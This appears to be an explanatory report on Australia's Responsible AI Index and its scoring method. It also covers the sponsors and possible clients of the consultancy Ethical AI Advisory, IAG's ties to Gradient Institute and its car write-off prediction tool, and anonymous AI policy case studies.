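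The results for small organisations show how much the method can affect scores. Organisations with 20 to 99 employees had the highest average score of any size group in 2022, at 64, but the lowest in 2025, at 40. Organisations with at least 1,000 employees averaged 47 in 2025. Different people answered each year, so the method may not explain all of the change. But small firms can be as confident as large ones even though they are much less likely to have set up an AI risk committee.

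The new score is better because a respondent has to claim something definite to earn a point. But it still relies on self-reporting, and it gives generous credit for plans. An organisation that had implemented none of the practices but planned to implement them all would score 50 and be classed as "Implementing". Going by the average number of practices under each heading, about a quarter of the 2024 mean came from plans.

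Fifth Quadrant kept this method for its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), so the results can be compared with those of 2024. It expanded the list to 45 practices to match the ten guardrails of the government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The mean score was 43, which is no real change from 2024 in a survey of 418 organisations, but the share at the Leading stage rose from 8 to 12 per cent.

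Fifth Quadrant still asked respondents how well they thought they were doing, but kept the answers separate from the score. Comparing those answers with what respondents had implemented supports the case against relying on self-rating. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025), 58 per cent were highly confident in their mechanisms for human control of AI, but only 23 per cent had implemented specific oversight and control measures. As in 2022, the size of the gap depends on which practice is compared. According to the full report, 37 per cent had mechanisms that let a human intervene in AI decisions, which is closer to what the confidence question asked about. Using that figure cuts the gap from 35 points to 21.

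A new self-assessment tool, sponsored by the National AI Centre, came out with the 2025 Index, and Fifth Quadrant announced both in *Turning responsible AI into practice* (2025). The tool scores an organisation, compares it with others of its size and in its industry, and gives tailored guidance on what to improve, according to *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, a page on the government's website for businesses. Less than two months later, the government's Guidance for AI Adoption replaced the ten guardrails.

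Nearly 250 organisations had completed the new tool by the time Fifth Quadrant reported on its use in 2026. Their mean score was 44, one point above the 2025 survey's mean. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* cites this closeness as evidence that 44 is "a fair reading of the national picture".

The organisations that used the self-assessment tool had a similar mean score to those in the survey, but the two groups differed in most other ways. Organisations chose whether to use the tool, and 31 per cent of those that did were at the lowest stage and 21 per cent at the highest, compared with 17 and 12 per cent in the survey. Fairness was the weakest of the five areas among the tool's users, whereas accountability was the weakest in the survey. The tool's users were also more likely to have engaged their business leaders on responsible AI (53 per cent, compared with 28 per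 cent in the survey), perhaps because companies that choose to assess themselves have usually discussed the subject with their leaders already.

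## Organisations and sectors named in public

Ethical AI Advisory did not name a paying client when it launched, when it formed its alliance with Gradient Institute or when the two merged. Telstra and the insurer IAG are the large companies most often named publicly alongside the firm, but as sponsors of the Responsible AI Index.

A client pays for advice or training, while a sponsor helps fund a project such as a survey and gets its name on the result. An alliance partner agrees to work alongside the firm. A company that Wallace praised in an interview may have had no dealings with the firm. When Gradient Institute announced the 2021 Index, it blurred these differences by describing two sponsors, a research firm and the consultancy as partners in the launch.

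| Organisation | Main relationship | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IAG | Sponsor | Sponsored the 2021 and 2022 editions of the Index |
| Telstra | Sponsor | Sponsored the 2021 edition |
| Transurban | Sponsor | Sponsored the 2022 edition, after the firm had merged |
| Gradient Institute | Alliance partner | Signed the alliance of September 2020 |
| Fifth Quadrant | Partner on the Index only | Developed the survey with the firm and Gradient |
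| National Australia Bank (NAB) | Praised as an example | Wallace listed it as a leader in AI |
| Commonwealth Bank | Praised as an example | Wallace listed it as a leader in AI |

Onalytica, an influencer-marketing company, published *An Interview with Dr. Catriona Wallace* (2021) six days after the merger. Asked which brands were leading the way, Wallace named Gradient Institute, IAG, Telstra, NAB and Commonwealth Bank for Australia. She was a director of Gradient, and IAG and Telstra had just sponsored her survey. Telstra and the two banks had also signed up for the government's 2019 trial, as had her own company, Flamingo AI. She was evidently naming organisations she knew, and her answer doesn't show that they were clients.

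Telstra and the banks also have their own ethical rules. Telstra's *Building Trust in the Age of AI* says the company committed to the government's principles "many years ago". CommBank's *Approach to Artificial Intelligence* sets out six principles that closely follow the government's eight, without separate headings for human-centred values and contestability. NAB has data ethics principles and has added questions about human rights to its reviews of data projects, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission. There is no sign that Ethical AI Advisory helped with any of these, though other outside advisers may have.

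### The search for a client

Telstra came closest to describing itself as a client. In September 2021 it released a podcast with Wallace, and in *Episode 14* it said she had been working with Telstra and the Australian Government on the Index, "a framework that develops Telstra’s capability for the ethical use of AI". Telstra mentioned no other project, and it did not say that it had paid for advice. It was sponsoring the Index. Developing a company's capability sounds like consulting, but Telstra may have meant that its staff would learn from the results or use the self-assessment tool.

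Telstra probably also overstated the government's part. Neither IAG nor Gradient listed the government among the Index's sponsors or partners in 2021. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023), a briefing to the minister on the second edition, named IAG and Transurban as the partners and treated the Index as an outside report that could help officials judge their own policies. It also included an offer from Gradient to include the minister's comments in a newspaper interview. Telstra may have been thinking of the government's eight principles, which Fifth Quadrant used in writing the questionnaire.

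Wallace's promotional material does not identify the consultancy's clients. A speaker profile from the agency Saxton describes them only as organisations concerned about the risks of AI. Her book *Checkmate Humanity* came out in mid-2022, after the merger. The Book Adviser, which managed the writing and production, says the book had two main co-authors and three contributors and was aimed at readers in business, government and universities, but mentions no consulting clients.

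Federal agencies generally have to publish contracts worth $10,000 or more on AusTender, the government's procurement website, so that is the best place to confirm any sizeable federal contract. Private companies have no similar duty to disclose what they spend on consultants.

About 137 organisations in the 2021 survey said they had consulted specialists in ethical AI. Some may have hired Wallace, but Fifth Quadrant did not identify the respondents or the specialists.

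The lack of names is only weak evidence that the firm had no clients, because confidentiality is common in consulting and a board that asks for help with AI ethics may be admitting that it has a problem. Gradient Institute offers senior leaders "confidential, focused sessions" and has published case studies about a bank and a government agency without naming either.

The merger announcement is slightly more informative, because in it Gradient Institute mentioned the Index and the joint courses but no advisory work for a client. These were only examples, and the firm could have advised clients on its own. Still, a consultancy with a large public success would probably have mentioned it. The firm was most likely a small practice that gave talks, taught executives and perhaps did some private advisory work.

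### Private, public and community sectors

The firm said it advised leaders in the private, public and community sectors. The evidence is strongest for the private sector, though it is indirect. Two large companies put money into research that the firm helped lead.

The evidence of public sector work is mostly stated intentions and Wallace's own account. On the day of the launch, *Catriona Wallace launches ethical AI consulting firm* reported that the consultancy "will also work with public sector organisations", drawing on her earlier contact with the Human Rights Commissioner and the industry minister. In October 2021 she told Onalytica that she worked extensively with governments as an adviser on AI. She did not say which governments, whether they paid her or whether the work went through the firm. People who sit on panels or attend consultations often describe themselves as advising government,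 and they may be unpaid.

Nothing confirms that Ethical AI Advisory did any work for the community sector (charities and other non-profit groups). Years after the merger, Gradient Institute ran eight webinars for more than 350 people from over 140 not-for-profits, according to its impact report for 2025.

Readers could easily mistake Gradient Institute's list of sectors for the firm's. On its undated consulting page, *Engineering ethics into AI systems*, the institute says it has worked in banking, insurance, education, health, retail, and social and government services. The page covers designing, building and measuring automated decision systems, which was Gradient's side of the alliance.

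### IAG's ties to Gradient Institute

IAG's links with Gradient more easily explain its sponsorship of the Index. IAG helped to found Gradient 16 months before Ethical AI Advisory opened. It was lead partner in the institute, alongside the University of Sydney and CSIRO's Data61, according to the university's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware artificial intelligence* (2018). Gradient's chief scientist, Tiberio Caetano, came from Ambiata, a data company IAG owned outright. Julie Batch, then IAG's chief customer officer, said the insurer hoped to be an early adopter of the institute's tools.

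The three founders jointly funded the institute, according to MINT Research's *Gradient Institute*. IAG was still sponsoring it when the second edition of the Index came out in 2023.

Batch also joined Gradient's board. Humantic AI's *Julie Batch* dates her appointment to March 2019, which is plausible, though a profile written for salespeople is a poor source for a date. The Org's *Julie Batch*, a biography apparently written when she took a new job at IAG in March 2021, already calls her a director of the institute, and Gradient Institute's *Our Team* still lists her on the board.

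She was therefore almost certainly a director of Gradient when IAG sponsored the first Index. IAG quoted her calling the self-assessment tool "a great way" for organisations to see where they stood, but did not mention her role at Gradient, one of the two organisations launching the tool. Wallace joined her on the board that October.

The ties extended to research. In August 2020 two Gradient fellows, Chris Dolman and Dimitri Semenovich, published a paper with Caetano and the philosopher Seth Lazar on the data that insurers should use to set prices. According to Gradient Institute's *Articles*, they argued that an insurer can have good reasons to reject a factor even if it is lawful and helps predict risk. Gradient's team page lists IAG as Semenovich's employer. Dolman was IAG's director of data and algorithmic ethics before he moved to Telstra. In 2025 IAG was a partner with Gradient and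 two universities in a publicly funded project on socially responsible insurance.

None of this is improper, and an insurer that wants to use AI fairly has good reason to fund research on it. IAG had backed Gradient for more than two years before the Index appeared, so its sponsorship doesn't imply that it was also buying advice from Wallace.

### IAG's tool for predicting write-offs

Of these companies, IAG has given the fullest public account of how it applied the government's principles. Its tool predicts whether a crashed car is a total loss, meaning the insurer will pay out rather than repair it.

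The models make their prediction when a customer lodges a claim, before a human assessor has looked at it. If a prediction of total loss has high enough confidence, IAG sends the customer messages explaining how total-loss claims work. IAG described this process in Gradient Institute's *IAG sponsors 2nd edition of Responsible AI Index, recommits to responsible AI*. By then it had sent the messages to around 20,000 people and reported no significant complaints.

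IAG said in 2021 that the tool had cut claims processing from over three weeks to a few days. It did not explain how it measured this, or whether the figure was an average for all write-offs or only for those the models had flagged. It also said the tool identified write-offs within days and sometimes hours. Customers benefit from learning quickly that their car is probably beyond repair, but they may still have to wait for the money. IAG later claimed a better customer experience but did not repeat the figure.

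Before launch, IAG checked the project against its own AI ethics framework and the government's principles. It gave three examples:

- **Wellbeing:** IAG made sure that the project's objective was to benefit customers, with no conflicting objectives, and wrote this down so that it could monitor the system against it later.
- **Reliability and safety:** it ran experiments to check that customers had a good experience, and set conservative thresholds to reduce the number of wrongly predicted write-offs.
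- **Fairness:** it considered the likely benefits and harms, and how they would fall across the population.

The thresholds are the most concrete of these. Telling someone that a repairable car is probably a write-off could distress them needlessly, or even send them looking for a replacement. If the models miss a real write-off, the claim presumably just goes through the ordinary process. It therefore makes sense to accept more missed write-offs in return for fewer false alarms.

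If the models accurately estimated each car's probability of being a write-off, and IAG wrote only to owners whose cars scored at least 95 per cent, no more than about 50 in every 1,000 messages would be wrong. A cut-off of 70 per cent would reach more owners of write-offs, but up to 300 in every 1,000 messages could be wrong. IAG has not published its cut-off or error rate.

IAG was vaguer about fairness. It did not say which customer groups it compared, or whether the models were less accurate for some, such as owners of older or unusual cars. In 2023 it said it tests its models for bias and corrects them where necessary, but it gave no results for this tool.

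The wellbeing check was probably easy to pass here, because a faster claim suits both the customer and the insurer. A harder test of the check would be IAG's use of AI to tailor its web pages and the default options in insurance quotes to each visitor. IAG says this improves the customer's experience and "supports IAG's growth", but a default that earns IAG more money may not be the best one for the customer.

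IAG credited its own framework and the government's principles for this work, and did not credit Ethical AI Advisory. It said it had taken part in a pilot of those principles in 2020–21, with the write-off tool as its case study. The Index could not have guided the tool's launch, because IAG was already using the tool when the first edition came out. IAG later said that its practices matched the Index's recommendations, but this does not show that the Index influenced them.

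### A bank writes an AI policy

Gradient Institute gives the best description of the sort of governance work that Ethical AI Advisory offered. In *Banking*, the institute says that an unnamed leading Australian bank hired it to help develop an AI policy and the processes to go with it.

Gradient and the bank ran workshops for staff from across the business, including technical, legal, risk and procurement teams. They first settled what the policy should cover, then drafted ethical principles and the policy. They also worked on the risks of AI, the stages of a system's life and who would be accountable for what.

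Including procurement staff in an ethics workshop is useful because a bank buys much of its AI from suppliers, and a policy written only by data scientists could easily miss those systems. It also helps if lawyers and risk managers argue over the wording during the workshop, since they would have to apply the policy after the consultants had left.

The central rule was that the bank's AI systems must follow the bank's own principles. This gives staff a reason to reject or change a system that the law would allow. Its effect depends on who checks each system and whether they can stop it, which Gradient did not describe. Gradient reported that the bank had credited it with an important role in shaping the policy, but gave no example of a system that changed as a result.

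Gradient did not date the case study, and the engagement does not appear in its dated list of articles, which runs from December 2018 to November 2023. The work could have happened before or after the merger. Gradient does not mention Ethical AI Advisory in the case study. Wallace's team may have done the work, which resembles what her firm promised boards, but Gradient had its own banking experience. By January 2021, it had helped Singapore's financial regulator and industry partners develop a way to assess the fairness of credit scoring and marketing systems.

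The bank's identity is just as uncertain. Like the unnamed bank, Commonwealth Bank bases its AI policies on its own principles, but any large bank might do the same.

Gradient Institute's other anonymous example, *Policy Guidance for Responsible AI Deployment*, is also undated. A government agency wanted AI policies that would work across several departments, for both public services and internal operations. Gradient reviewed how the agency used AI, held workshops and wrote the policy frameworks. It claims that the people involved reached agreement twice as fast, but does not say compared with what.
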